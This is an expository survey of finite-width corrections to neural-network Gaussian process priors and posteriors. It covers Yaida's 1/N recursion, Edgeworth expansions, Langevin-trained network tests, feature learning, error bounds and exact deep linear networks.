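When a wide network's random kernel varies only a little, we can calculate the effect of that variation by hand instead of sampling it. *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths* (Yaida, 2019) does this to first order in 1/N. It first derives a finite network's prior over functions, one layer at a time, and then conditions that prior on the labels.

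### The recursion from layer to layer

Take any four inputs x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. Let Φ^(ℓ)(1,2) be the covariance between a layer-ℓ unit's inputs h_ℓ(x₁) and h_ℓ(x₂) when all the weights in the layers below are fixed. To first order in 1/N, three tables describe this random kernel:

E[Φ^(ℓ)(1,2)] = K^(ℓ)(1,2) + S^(ℓ)(1,2)/N

Cov[Φ^(ℓ)(1,2), Φ^(ℓ)(3,4)] = V^(ℓ)(1,2; 3,4)/N

K is the infinite-width kernel and S is its 1/N shift. The fourth cumulant of a unit's input is the sum of V(1,2; 3,4), V(1,3; 2,4) and V(1,4; 2,3), divided by N. If all four network inputs are the same, this is 3V/N, or three times the variance of the kernel, as before.

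Yaida proves by induction that all higher cumulants are of order 1/N² or smaller. To order 1/N, the three tables of one layer therefore determine those of the next, and the recursion is closed. Write φ₁ for φ(u₁), where the u's are jointly Gaussian with covariance K^(ℓ). Let D₁₂(a,b) be the derivative of K^(ℓ+1)(1,2) with respect to K^(ℓ)(a,b), and D₁₂(a,b; a′,b′) the corresponding second derivative. If all hidden layers have width N, then

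K^(ℓ+1)(1,2) = c·E[φ₁φ₂]

V^(ℓ+1)(1,2; 3,4) = c²·Cov[φ₁φ₂, φ₃φ₄] + Σ D₁₂(a,b)·D₃₄(a′,b′)·V^(ℓ)(a,b; a′,b′)

S^(ℓ+1)(1,2) = Σ D₁₂(a,b)·S^(ℓ)(a,b) + ½ Σ D₁₂(a,b; a′,b′)·V^(ℓ)(a,b; a′,b′)

The first line is the NNGP recursion. The line for V has two parts because a layer's kernel fluctuates for two reasons. The covariance term arises because the kernel is an average over only N units. The term with derivatives arises because those units share a kernel from the layer below, which also fluctuates, and the derivatives determine how much those fluctuations change this layer's kernel. The shift S arises because the average of a curved function of a fluctuating kernel differs from the function evaluated at the average kernel.

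S and V are zero in the first layer, whose inputs h_1 are exactly Gaussian. Yaida writes the derivatives as Gaussian averages, such as the average of φ₁φ₂(u_a u_b − K(a,b)), so the formulas also work for activation functions with kinks. Each average involves at most four Gaussian variables, so numerical integration is practical. For polynomial activation functions, Wick's theorem gives the averages exactly.

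### Linear and ReLU networks

In a linear network with c = 1, the kernel is the same in every layer, so its derivatives are 1 or 0 and its second derivatives vanish. S therefore stays at zero. Each hidden layer adds the same amount to V, which Wick's theorem gives as K(1,3)K(2,4) + K(1,4)K(2,3). If the hidden widths are N₁, …, N_L, the covariance of the output kernel is

Cov[Φ(1,2), Φ(3,4)] = (1/N₁ + … + 1/N_L)·[K(1,3)K(2,4) + K(1,4)K(2,3)]

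For ReLU with c = 2 and a single input, the variance is also unchanged from layer to layer, so S is again zero. The average of φ⁴ is 3K²/2 and the average of φ² is K/2, so each layer adds 4·(3/2 − 1/4)K² = 5K² to V. Therefore

Var(Φ) = 5·(1/N₁ + … + 1/N_L)·K²

With equal widths, the sum is L/N. Equal widths also minimise the sum for a fixed total number of hidden units. For three hidden layers of 200 units, the kernel's variance is 7.5% of K², so its standard deviation is 27% of K. Yaida concludes that the expansion typically works when depth is much smaller than width.

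Other activation functions can amplify the fluctuations. For φ(z) = z^p and one input, each layer's kernel is proportional to the p-th power of the kernel below, so relative fluctuations grow by a factor of p. The part of V/K² inherited from the layer below grows by a factor of p², which is 4 for a quadratic activation function. Each quadratic layer also adds 10.7 to V/K², about twice as much as a ReLU layer.

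### A Gaussian times a small quartic term

We can now write down the prior over outputs. Let f be the vector of outputs on the P training inputs and x₀, let K be their (P + 1) × (P + 1) kernel, and set g = K⁻¹f. With the tables of the output layer,

p(f) ∝ exp[ −½ f·K⁻¹f + (1/2N) Σ J(a,b) g_a g_b + (1/8N) Σ V(a,b; a′,b′) g_a g_b g_a′ g_b′ ]

J(a,b) = S(a,b) − Σ K⁻¹(a′,b′)·[ V(a,a′; b,b′) + ½V(a,b; a′,b′) ]

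The quartic term makes large outputs more likely. On its own it would also increase the variance, so the J term compensates and leaves the covariance at K + S/N.

With one input, expanding the exponential to first order gives a Gaussian density multiplied by

1 + (V/8NK²)·(f⁴/K² − 6f²/K + 3)

The polynomial in brackets is the fourth Hermite polynomial in f/√K. Antognini (2019) had derived this correction for one hidden layer in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes* and tested it on ensembles of 10 million random networks with 8 to 148 units. The measured correction fell as N^(−1.07), close to the predicted 1/N. For a ReLU layer with N = 100 and K = 1, the formula gives a density about 2% higher than the Gaussian at zero, 3% lower at two standard deviations and twice as high at four.

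The expansion is unreliable in the tails because a correction that doubles the density is not small. The exponential form is worse there, because its positive quartic term eventually outgrows the Gaussian's quadratic term and the integral diverges. The prior is therefore useful only as an expansion in 1/N.

The formula also requires the number of outputs to stay fixed as the width grows. In a hidden layer, the quartic term would sum over N² pairs of units, so its factor of 1/N would not make it small. Roberts and Yaida solve this by integrating out all but the few units that appear in a given average, which changes the coefficient of the quadratic term.

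### A million random networks

Yaida tested the predicted prior on a single 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. The main test used networks with layers of 784, n, 2n and 1 units. For each n, Yaida compared the formula with a histogram of the outputs of a million random networks. An appendix repeats the test with one hidden layer and with the quadratic activation function. The table gives the approximate smallest n at which theory and experiment still agreed, and the relative variance that the recursion predicts for the kernel at that width.

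| Activation | Hidden widths | Smallest n | Var(Φ)/K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | n | 10 | 0.20 |
| Linear | n, 2n | 10 | 0.30 |
| ReLU | n | 30 | 0.17 |
| ReLU | n, 2n | 30 | 0.25 |
| Quadratic | n | 30 | 0.36 |
| Quadratic | n, 2n | 100 | 0.48 |

The smallest widths differ by a factor of ten, but the kernel variances differ by less than a factor of three. This suggests that the size of the kernel's fluctuations matters more than the width. For the linear network with hidden widths of 10 and 20, the exact relative variance is 1.2 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.32, so the first-order prediction of 0.30 is only 6% too low.

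These are good results for such narrow networks, but they test only the prior at one input. Conditioning on many labels is a harder test, because the observed labels may lie where the prior density is small and the relative error is large.

### Conditioning on the labels

Yaida conditions at zero temperature, although later work adds label noise. Let m = k·K_D⁻¹y be the GP prediction at x₀ and s² its variance. The calculation has three steps:

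1. Set the training outputs in the prior equal to y, which leaves a function of f₀ alone.
2. Write f₀ = m + δ. The Gaussian part of the exponent becomes −δ²/2s², plus a constant.
3. Expand the rest of the exponential to first order in 1/N, multiply by δ, and average over the Gaussian δ with Wick's theorem. Only terms with odd powers of δ contribute to the mean.

Set α = K_D⁻¹y and t = K_D⁻¹k. After some simplification, the posterior mean is

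E[f₀|y] = m + (1/N) Σ_μ α_μ·[ A(0,μ) − Σ_ν t_ν A(ν,μ) ]

A(a,μ) = S(a,μ) + ½ Σ_νρ V(a,μ; ν,ρ)·[α_ν α_ρ − K_D⁻¹(ν,ρ)] − Σ_νρ V(a,ν; μ,ρ)·K_D⁻¹(ν,ρ)

Expanding the prediction and evidence of each Gaussian process in the mixture around Φ = K gives the same formula and shows where each part comes from. S appears because the average kernel of a finite network is not exactly K. The part with α_ν α_ρ comes from the evidence, which gives more weight to kernels under which the labels are more probable. This part would average to zero if the labels were typical draws from the Gaussian prior, because α_ν α_ρ would then equal K_D⁻¹(ν,ρ) on average. The last sum appears because the prediction depends on the inverse of the kernel, so fluctuations in the kernel change the average prediction even without reweighting.

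With one training example and one hidden layer, the correction is short enough to evaluate by hand. If K(1,1) = 1, it equals

(1/2N)·y(y² − 3)·[ V(0,1; 1,1) − k·V(1,1; 1,1) ]

In the earlier ReLU example, two inputs with correlation 0.5 have output covariance k = 0.609. Then V(1,1; 1,1) = 5 and V(0,1; 1,1) = 2.63, so the bracket is −0.41. For y = 2 and N = 100, the correction to the GP prediction of 1.22 is −0.004. The prediction falls because a large label makes kernels with a larger variance at the training input more likely, and in those kernels the covariance with the test input is also larger, but by a smaller percentage than the variance.

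The correction grows roughly as the cube of the label. For y = 5 the formula gives −0.23, but this value is unreliable because increasing Φ(1,1) by one standard deviation, from 1 to 1.22, makes the evidence about nine times larger. A first-order expansion cannot describe such a large reweighting. Many training examples can have the same effect even when each label is of ordinary size, so the expansion can break down when P is large.

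For deep linear networks, the mean has no correction at any order in 1/N if the labels are exact and K_D is invertible. Once we fix all the weights above the first layer, the output is a Gaussian process whose kernel is a multiple of K, and the multiple cancels in the mean, k·K_D⁻¹y. Yaida found that the correction vanishes at order 1/N, but expected one to appear at a higher order. The variance does change with width, because the multiple does not cancel there. With prior variance 1, covariance 0.8 and y = 2, a linear network with one hidden layer of 100 units has a predictive variance of about 0.371, compared with 0.36 at infinite width.

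### Finite width on handwritten digits

Yaida also applied the formula for the mean to MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. The network had one hidden layer with the quadratic activation function and c = 1/3. For each training-set size, Yaida averaged the accuracy on 10,000 test images over ten random choices of training images. With few training examples, accuracy was highest at a finite width. Yaida interprets this as regularisation, meaning that finite width reduces overfitting, and calls for larger experiments.

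The evidence for that interpretation is limited. The test used only the first-order formula and sampled no finite networks, so it does not establish whether their true posteriors would have the same peak. The quadratic activation function also has unusually large kernel fluctuations, so higher-order terms may matter at moderate widths.

### The four-index table

The sum in the formula for the mean uses V for every combination of four training examples, so a full table of V has P⁴ entries. V does not change if we swap the two inputs within a pair or swap the pairs, which reduces the number of distinct entries by a factor of about eight.

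| Training examples P | Kernel matrix | Full table V | Distinct entries of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 KB | 0.8 GB | 0.1 GB |
| 1,000 | 8 MB | 8 TB | 1 TB |
| 10,000 | 0.8 GB | 80,000 TB | 10,000 TB |

Roberts and Yaida write that the memory and computation grow "terrifyingly quickly" with the size of the dataset. They consider exact Bayesian learning impractical for large datasets even at infinite width, and turn to gradient training, where the computation per step is only proportional to P.

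K^(ℓ+1)(1,2) depends only on the three kernel entries for x₁ and x₂, so the sum in the recursion for V has at most nine terms, all involving the same four inputs. Roberts and Yaida describe this as a consequence of marginalisation, meaning that the joint distribution of a few outputs does not depend on which other inputs are in the dataset. Each entry of V can therefore be computed separately when it is needed, without storing the whole table, although there are still P⁴ entries.

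We can avoid this cost too, because the posterior mean needs only certain sums over V. For one hidden layer, V is an average over a single random hidden unit, so we can do the sums inside the average. Let φ_D be the unit's activations on the training inputs and φ₀ its activation on x₀, and define

r = φ₀ − t·φ_D, s = α·φ_D, q = φ_D·K_D⁻¹φ_D

Then the whole correction to the mean is

(c²/2N)·E[ r·s·(s² − 3q) ]

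We estimate it by drawing random hidden units and averaging. Once K_D is factorised, each draw takes about P² operations. With 10,000 examples and 10,000 draws, the total is around 10¹² operations, only a few times as many as the factorisation. The number of draws needed depends on how much the product varies from unit to unit.

The same approach works for deeper networks because V/N is a covariance between kernel entries. We can sample random kernels from the prior and average the corresponding products. The resulting error is of higher order in 1/N. For linear and polynomial activation functions, V is a sum of products of entries of K, so ordinary matrix operations can replace many of the sums.

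### Coupled outputs and moving features

As noted earlier, a network's outputs are independent under the prior only at infinite width. Roberts and Yaida use the expansion to calculate how strongly a finite width couples them. For two outputs f₁ and f₂ at one input, observing f₁ changes the variance of f₂:

E[f₂²|f₁] = K + ½(f₁² − K)·V/(NK²)

In a network with one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units and K = 1, conditioning on f₁ = 3 raises the variance of f₂ from 1 to 1.2. An unusually large output is evidence that the shared kernel is large, which makes other large outputs more likely. Roberts and Yaida compare this to Hebbian learning, the idea from neuroscience that cells that are repeatedly active together become associated.

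The outputs are also coupled in the posterior. For a network with M outputs, the formula for A(a,μ) contains the sum of α_ν α_ρ over all outputs, minus M·K_D⁻¹(ν,ρ). One output's labels affect the predictions for the others only through products of pairs, so reversing the sign of all that output's labels leaves the other predictions unchanged. We can therefore use these labels to infer how large the shared kernel is likely to be, but not the sign of another output.

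The features also move. To first order, conditioning changes the average kernel of the last hidden layer by

E[Φ(a,b)|y] − E[Φ(a,b)] = (1/2N) Σ_μν V(a,b; μ,ν)·[α_μ α_ν − K_D⁻¹(μ,ν)]

The amount of feature learning thus depends on how the labels differ from what is expected under the prior. For one ReLU layer with prior variance 1 and label y = 2, the formula reproduces the earlier value of 7.5/N. The inputs a and b need not be training inputs, so the labels also change the representation of new inputs.

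In a footnote, Roberts and Yaida say that the change one layer further down is of order 1/N². A linear network with two hidden layers is a counterexample. For one input with K = 1, its kernel is the product of two independent random factors, one from each hidden layer. Because the factors have the same distribution and the evidence depends only on their product, conditioning shifts both equally. To first order, each rises by (y² − 1)/N, so the lower layer changes as much as the upper one, at order 1/N.

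### Averaging over inputs instead of weights

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also pass cumulants from layer to layer, but they use them to estimate the average output of one network with fixed random weights over Gaussian inputs, without conditioning on any data. For a fixed depth, polynomial activation functions and a small enough target error ε, they prove that their method reaches a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to N/ε², compared with N²/ε² for running sampled inputs through the network. In tests on ReLU networks of width 256, it outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, it did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The guarantees do not extend to trained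 networks, in which particular higher-order cumulants can become important. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, ARC plans to give the algorithm "advice" about which of these to track, and to update the advice with each gradient step. The advice might be a more structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw.

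## Finite-width corrections tested on trained networks

Yaida compared the finite-width prior with random networks but did not compare the posterior with trained networks. Naveh, Ben David and colleagues did this in *Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients* (2021). They derived corrections of order 1/N for the posterior mean and variance, allowing for label noise, and checked the predicted means against networks they had trained until the outputs settled.

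### The Edgeworth series

Their calculation starts from the Edgeworth series, a standard description of distributions that are close to Gaussian. The logarithm of a characteristic function is a power series whose coefficients are the cumulants κ_r. The odd cumulants of a network's output vanish because the last-layer weights are symmetric around zero, so for one input

E[exp(iτf)] = exp( −½Kτ² + κ₄τ⁴/4! − κ₆τ⁶/6! + … )

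If we keep only the first term, f is Gaussian. To get the density, expand the other terms in powers and transform back. Each factor of iτ becomes a derivative with a minus sign, and each derivative of a Gaussian density is that density times a polynomial, known as a Hermite polynomial. The result is

p(f) = φ_K(f)·[ 1 + (κ₄/24K²)·H₄ + (κ₆/720K³)·H₆ + (κ₄²/1152K⁴)·H₈ + … ]

where φ_K is the Gaussian density with variance K, and each Hermite polynomial is evaluated at f/√K. The fourth cumulant is of order 1/N and the sixth of order 1/N². The H₄ term is therefore the whole first-order correction, and it is the one Antognini and Yaida found. For several inputs, κ₄ becomes a table U(1,2,3,4)/N, where U(1,2,3,4) is the sum of Yaida's V over the three ways of pairing the inputs.

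The truncated series always integrates to 1, whereas the integral of Yaida's exponential form diverges. But the truncated series can become negative. For one ReLU layer and one input, this happens only at widths of three or less, but with many inputs it happens at larger widths too. For example, in a linear network with one hidden layer of width N and P linearly independent inputs, the average value of f·K_D⁻¹f under the prior is P. At an output vector f with this value, the first-order density is the Gaussian density times 1 − P/(2N), which is negative when P exceeds 2N.

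### Noisy gradient descent as a sampler

Naveh and colleagues train their networks with gradient descent on the full dataset, adding weight decay and random noise. In the notation used here, each step is

θ ← θ − η·[ γθ + ½∇Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ))² ] + √(2ηT)·ξ

where η is the learning rate, γ the strength of the weight decay and ξ a fresh standard Gaussian vector. If η is small and training runs long enough to reach equilibrium, the weights have probability density proportional to

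exp[ −(γ/2T)|θ|² − (1/2T) Σ_μ (y_μ − f(x_μ))² ]

This is the Bayesian posterior at temperature T, with prior variance T/γ for each weight. A prior variance of c/N requires γ = TN/c, so wider layers need stronger weight decay.

This is a Langevin sampler without momentum or an acceptance test. It resembles ordinary training, which differs mainly in that its noise comes from small batches of data. Naveh and colleagues argue that this difference matters little when the noise and the learning rate are small. They acknowledge that moderate learning rates often improve performance, an effect their theory leaves out.

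For an infinitely wide network trained this way, the average output over time is the NNGP's posterior mean. Noiseless gradient descent instead gives predictions based on the neural tangent kernel.

### Corrections to the mean and variance

Let α = A⁻¹y and t = A⁻¹k, where A = K_D + T·I as before. The Gaussian process predicts k·α at the new input x₀, which we label 0. Define two combinations of the fourth cumulants:

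U′(μ,ν,ρ) = U(0,μ,ν,ρ) − Σ_σ t_σ U(σ,μ,ν,ρ)

U″(μ,ν) = U(0,0,μ,ν) − 2Σ_ρ t_ρ U(0,ρ,μ,ν) + Σ_ρσ t_ρ t_σ U(ρ,σ,μ,ν)

Both have a simple meaning. Write r = f(x₀) − t·f_D for the part of the new output that the Gaussian process fails to predict from the training outputs. Then U′/N is the joint fourth cumulant of r and three training outputs, and U″/N is that of two copies of r and two training outputs. To first order in 1/N,

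E[f₀|y] = k·α + (1/6N) Σ_μνρ U′(μ,ν,ρ)·[ α_μ α_ν α_ρ − 3A⁻¹(μ,ν) α_ρ ]

Var[f₀|y] = K(x₀,x₀) − k·t + (1/2N) Σ_μν U″(μ,ν)·[ α_μ α_ν − A⁻¹(μ,ν) ]

Here K is the network's actual prior covariance, which can differ from the infinite-width kernel by a term of order 1/N if the network has two or more nonlinear hidden layers. At zero temperature, the formula for the mean agrees with Yaida's.

As in Yaida's formula, the correction to the mean has a part cubic in the labels. The variance now depends on the labels too, through the products α_μ α_ν.

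### One training point by hand

For a linear network with one hidden layer, a single noiseless training point is enough to show both effects. The fourth cumulants are

U(1,2,3,4) = 2·[ K(1,2)K(3,4) + K(1,3)K(2,4) + K(1,4)K(2,3) ]

Write K for the prior variance at the training input, K₀ for that at the new input and k for their covariance. Then t = k/K, and the Gaussian process has variance s² = K₀ − k²/K. For the mean we need

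U′ = 6kK − (k/K)·6K² = 0

so the correction vanishes. For the variance,

U″ = (2K₀K + 4k²) − 12k² + 6k² = 2Ks²

Since α = y/K and A⁻¹ = 1/K, the variance is

Var[f₀|y] = s²·[ 1 + (y²/K − 1)/N ]

A label that is large relative to the prior, with y² > K, increases the uncertainty at the new input, and a smaller label reduces it. The kernel here is qK, where q is random, so a large label is evidence for a large q, which also increases the variance at the new input.

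We can check the formula because the exact answer needs only a one-dimensional integral over q. For K = 1, y = 2 and N = 10, the formula multiplies s² by 1.30, and the exact factor is 1.26. For y = 5 and N = 100, the formula gives a factor of 1.24, and the exact factor is 1.20.

With label noise, the correction to the mean is no longer zero, because a larger q strengthens the signal relative to the noise. If both prior variances are 1, k = 0.8, T = 0.25 and y = 4, the Gaussian process predicts 2.56, and the correction at N = 100 adds 0.04.

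### Fully connected networks

Naveh and colleagues ran their main test on networks with one hidden layer, using inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in 16 dimensions. The labels came from a random quadratic function of the input. They trained on 110 examples at T = 0.2 for 2 million steps and averaged the outputs over time and over separate runs.

A quadratic function in 16 dimensions has 136 coefficients, so 110 examples cannot determine it. This makes the test more demanding, because if the data determined the function, every reasonable method would predict nearly the same values, and agreement between network and theory would be weak evidence for the theory. Here the network's average output was much closer to the Gaussian-process prediction than to the true value.

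If the leading correction for a network of width N is of order 1/N, the squared gap between the network and the Gaussian process should fall as 1/N². It did so above a width of about 500, for both ReLU and quadratic activation functions. With the quadratic function, adding the correction further reduced the squared gap by more than a factor of ten. Below a width of about 100, the correction made the predictions worse.

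This threshold is higher than the one in Yaida's test of the prior, which used one input and no labels. Conditioning on many labels may explain the difference, although the two tests also used different inputs.

ReLU is harder to treat because U has no convenient closed form for four different inputs. Naveh and colleagues expand it in powers of the correlations between inputs, which are typically about 1/√N₀ for random inputs. The expansion can diverge when the same input appears more than once among the four. They suggest either dropping those entries of U when the dataset is large, since such entries are then a small minority, or changing variables.

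### The size of the training set

The correction to the mean is largest for datasets of intermediate size. In calculations with quadratic targets, Naveh and colleagues found that it grows in proportion to the dataset size P when P is small and shrinks as 1/P when P is large. The error of the Gaussian process also shrinks as 1/P when P is large.

They explain the decline by replacing sums over training examples with averages over the input distribution. The kernel then has eigenfunctions with eigenvalues λ_i, and the Gaussian process reproduces each component of the target with its size multiplied by

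λ_i / (λ_i + T/P)

For λ_i = 0.01 and T = 0.2, this factor is 0.5 with 20 examples and 0.99 with 2,000. In the same approximation, the finite-width correction depends on the target only through the part that the Gaussian process has not learned, so it is zero if the infinite-width prediction is perfect. For a target made of a few eigenfunctions, the unlearned part shrinks as T/P. In the cubic term, a factor of (P/T)³ offsets this, so the decline must come from U′, which shrinks as the Gaussian process gets better at predicting the fourth cumulant. For the linear term, the evidence for a decline is numerical.

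The result covers only the first-order term, at fixed width and with noisy labels. It does not show that the rest of the series is small when P is comparable to N. Given enough data on a learnable target, any reasonable method approaches the right answer, so the mean can be accurate even if the hidden kernel has changed a lot.

### Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

Naveh and colleagues also trained networks with six convolutional layers and two fully connected ones on CIFAR-10 images. Here N is the number of channels (filters) in each convolutional layer. With only ten training images, the squared gap to the Gaussian process again fell as 1/N². With 1,000 images, it fell as N^(−1.77) at the largest N they reached. This experiment tested how fast the gap closes, not the corrected predictions.

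The finite networks had a lower test error than their Gaussian process, and this advantage faded as channels were added. A possible reason is weight sharing. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position in the image, while a locally connected layer has a separate filter for each position. Without pooling, which averages over positions before the fully connected layers, both kinds of layer lead to the same NNGP. The next layer's weights at different positions are independent with mean zero, so the covariance never combines activations from two positions. The fourth cumulant does combine them, and activations at two positions are correlated if they come from the same filter, which changes U. Weight sharing therefore affects the predictions at order 1/N, but this effect disappears in the infinite-width limit.

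It is less certain whether this explains the success of trained convolutional networks. Naveh and colleagues cite one comparison in which networks without pooling beat the corresponding Gaussian processes by about 17% in accuracy on CIFAR-10, and another in which infinitely wide networks of this kind did better than finite ones. Training methods differed between the studies, and Naveh and colleagues' own experiment did not include a locally connected network.

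### Did the networks reach equilibrium?

All these tests assume that training reached the posterior. Naveh and colleagues need only the average output to converge, a weaker condition than sampling the full distribution of weights. They found that outputs lost correlation with their past values much faster than weights did. For networks of width 200, the variance of the time-averaged output fell in inverse proportion to the averaging time, as expected if a run keeps producing independent samples. Halving the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0005 left the results almost unchanged, so the finite step size probably caused little error.

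None of this rules out the possibility that every run missed some region. The best evidence that the sampler reached equilibrium is its close agreement with the corrected formula at many widths, which would be unlikely if the sampler were badly biased. That agreement is for the mean, and the formula for the variance did not get a comparable test.

### The first correction to hidden-layer kernels

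The same reweighting that changes the predictions also changes the hidden layers. Zavatone-Veth, Canatar and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotics of representation learning in finite Bayesian neural networks*, argue that the first correction has nearly the same form in every architecture with a linear last layer and Gaussian label noise. Let O be any quantity that depends only on the hidden weights, such as an entry of some layer's kernel. For a network with one output,

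E[O|y] = E[O] + ½ Σ_μν [ α_μ α_ν − A⁻¹(μ,ν) ]·Cov[O, Φ(μ,ν)] + …

The formula follows from weighting each setting of the hidden weights by its evidence. To first order, this shifts the average of O by the covariance of O with the log evidence. The bracket multiplied by ½ is the derivative of the log evidence with respect to Φ(μ,ν). The architecture affects the formula only through the infinite-width kernel and the prior averages and covariances. At zero temperature, choosing O = Φ(a,b) gives the formula of Roberts and Yaida, who announced their derivation later. At high temperature, α_μ α_ν is of order 1/T² while A⁻¹ is of order 1/T, so the labels have little influence.

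In a deep linear network with c = 1, hidden layers of equal width, and exact labels, the average kernel of layer ℓ on the training inputs becomes

K_D + (ℓ/N)·( y yᵀ − K_D )

The kernel moves a small distance from the similarity of the inputs towards the similarity of the labels, and the distance grows in proportion to depth. For example, suppose two inputs have prior variance 1 and covariance 0.8, and their labels are +1 and −1. In a network with one hidden layer of 100 units, the average covariance of the inputs falls to 0.782.

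Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested the prediction with Langevin sampling. In linear networks with two hidden layers, trained on 5,000 images of handwritten digits, the change in each kernel fell as 1/N, and the second layer's kernel changed twice as much as the first's. Results for linear convolutional networks trained on 50 digits also agreed well with the theory.

For deep nonlinear networks the required covariances usually have no closed form, so they could check only the general pattern. They trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on 1,000 digits. When all layers widened together, every layer's kernel approached its infinite-width value at a rate of about 1/N. When one layer stayed narrow, only the kernel of the layer before it approached that limit. The narrow layer and the one after it kept learning features, however wide the other layers became. This matches the linear theory,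 in which the change in a layer's kernel depends on the sum of 1/N_ℓ over all hidden layers up to and including that layer.

They present the general formula as a conjecture. They do not bound the omitted terms, and they assume a fixed dataset and few outputs relative to the width. If the labels for different outputs are similar in size, the correction with M outputs is M times as large as with one output, so a wide network with very many outputs can still be far from its Gaussian-process limit.

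### Marginalising a non-Gaussian prior

A Gaussian prior is convenient because we can drop an output by deleting its row and column from the kernel. Yaida's exponential form does not have this property. Integrating one output out of the exponential of a quartic polynomial changes the coefficients for the others. Lu (2023), in *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks*, restores the simple rule by leaving the derivatives in the Edgeworth series unevaluated:

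p(f) = [ 1 + (1/24N) Σ U(a,b,c,d) ∂_a ∂_b ∂_c ∂_d ] φ_K(f)

Here ∂_a is the derivative with respect to the output on input a. If we integrate over f₁, every term containing ∂₁ becomes the integral of a derivative and vanishes, because the density is zero at infinity. The remaining terms have the same form, with the first input deleted from U and K. *A self consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects* (2021) uses a similar form for the outputs on the training inputs and one test input and includes all the higher cumulants.

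Gaussian label noise is also easy to include, because adding it to the outputs commutes with taking derivatives. The evidence is then the same expression evaluated at f = y, with A in place of K. To get the posterior predictive, we add the test output to the list of variables and divide the resulting joint density by the evidence.

Lu works through a network with one hidden layer of cosine units and one exact label. If the prior variances are 1 and the covariance is k, the mean stays at ky, and the variance is

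(1 − k²)·[ 1 + 4(2 − k²)(y² − 1)/(16N + H₄(y)) ]

For k = 0.8, y = 2 and N = 100, this gives 0.364, compared with 0.36 for the Gaussian process and 0.371 for the linear network of the same width. The effect is smaller because the cosine network's kernel varies less, with a variance of 0.5/N instead of 2/N. Lu calls the unchanged mean accidental, and it does change if the label is noisy. (The noisy formula in the paper has a minus sign before the correction, but the paper's general formulas give a plus.)

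The variance agrees with the formula of Naveh and colleagues to first order in 1/N. Even with H₄(y) in the denominator, the expression is unreliable for extreme labels, because it returns to the Gaussian-process variance as y grows, whereas the true variance of this network increases without limit. The differential form simplifies the algebra but has the same range of validity as the first-order series.

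### Error bounds at any order

Until recently, no theorem bounded the error of these expansions for several inputs. Celli (2026), in *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Edgeworth Expansions for Multivariate Neural Network Outputs*, proves such bounds at every order. The proof organises the series by the moments of the random kernel instead of the cumulants of the output. For one input,

p(f) ≈ φ_K(f)·[ 1 + Σ_j E[(Φ − K)^j]/(j!·2^j·K^j)·H_2j(f/√K) ], for j = 1, …, 2m − 1

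Given Φ, the output has density φ_Φ. We Taylor-expand this density around Φ = K and average over Φ. The expansion works when Φ is close to K, and in wide networks large deviations are rare enough to control separately. The first omitted term is of order E[(Φ − K)^(2m)], which is proportional to 1/N^m.

For a fixed list of inputs, Celli shows that the total variation distance between the network's prior and this approximation is at most a constant times 1/N^m. The bound requires an activation function that grows no faster than a polynomial, invertible infinite-width kernel matrices, and hidden widths that grow at the same rate. If K is the exact prior covariance, the error is also at least a constant times 1/N^m, so the rate cannot be improved. The case m = 1 is the Gaussian approximation, with its known 1/N error. For m = 2, the series includes H₄ and H₆, and the error is of order 1/N². The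 H₆ term is also of order 1/N², so even without it, the H₄ correction reduces the error from order 1/N to order 1/N².

More terms do not always help at a given width. For one ReLU layer and K = 1, the series begins

1 + (5/8N)·H₄ + (11/12N²)·H₆

In Celli's plots, approximations with these terms were mostly more accurate than the Gaussian at small widths, but adding H₈ made the result worse unless the network was very wide. High-degree Hermite polynomials oscillate strongly, which can cause this, but the problem may look worse in the plots than it is. The printed coefficient of H₈ shrinks only as 1/N, while the coefficient calculated from the fourth moment of the kernel is approximately 25/(128N²).

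Celli proves that if the likelihood is bounded and continuous, computing the posterior from the approximate prior instead of the true one also gives an error of at most a constant times 1/N^m. With Gaussian label noise, the approximate posterior can be written explicitly as a Gaussian multiplied by the same polynomials and renormalised. The theorem gives no matching lower bound for posteriors.

The constants matter more here than for the prior. In their 2025 bound for the Gaussian approximation, Celli and Peccati show how the constant depends on the data. If a is the acceptance rate of rejection sampling, which is the evidence divided by the largest value of the likelihood, their bound on the posterior error is approximately

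(D/N)·(1/a)·(1 + 1/a)

where D does not depend on the width. A similar bound applies to predictions at new inputs. In the earlier example with T = 0.01, the rate was 6.1% for one training example, so the factor multiplying D/N is about 285. For ten uncorrelated examples, it is about 2 × 10²⁴. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem guarantees nothing useful at realistic widths. Celli's proof for higher orders follows the same strategy, so its constant probably grows in a similar way.

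## Deep linear networks: an exact posterior at any width

First-order formulas don't indicate when they fail, and checking them by sampling takes a lot of computation. Linear networks, in which φ(h) = h, have an exact solution against which the formulas can be checked. Such a network can only compute linear functions, f(x) = θ·x, but θ is a product of L + 1 layers of weights. The prior over θ is therefore non-Gaussian, and the posterior over the weights is as curved as in the two-weight example.

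### One random number instead of a random matrix

The previous sections averaged over the last layer first, but in a linear network we can start with the first layer. If we fix all the weights above it, their product is a vector a with N entries, and the output is f(x) = a·W_1x. Since this is linear in the Gaussian weights W_1, the outputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariance |a|²·x·x′/N₀. With c = 1 the infinite-width kernel is K(x, x′) = x·x′/N₀, so the covariance is sK, where s = |a|².

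With one hidden layer, s = |w|² is the random number q from the earlier linear example, a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom, divided by N. With more layers, multiplying w by W_L gives a new vector. Given w, its entries are independent Gaussians with variance |w|²/N, so its squared length is |w|² times a fresh variable of the same kind. Continuing down to W_2 gives

s = q_1 q_2 ⋯ q_L, with each q_ℓ an independent χ²_N/N

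If the widths differ, each factor has its own N_ℓ. The prior mean of s is 1 and its variance is (1 + 2/N)^L − 1.

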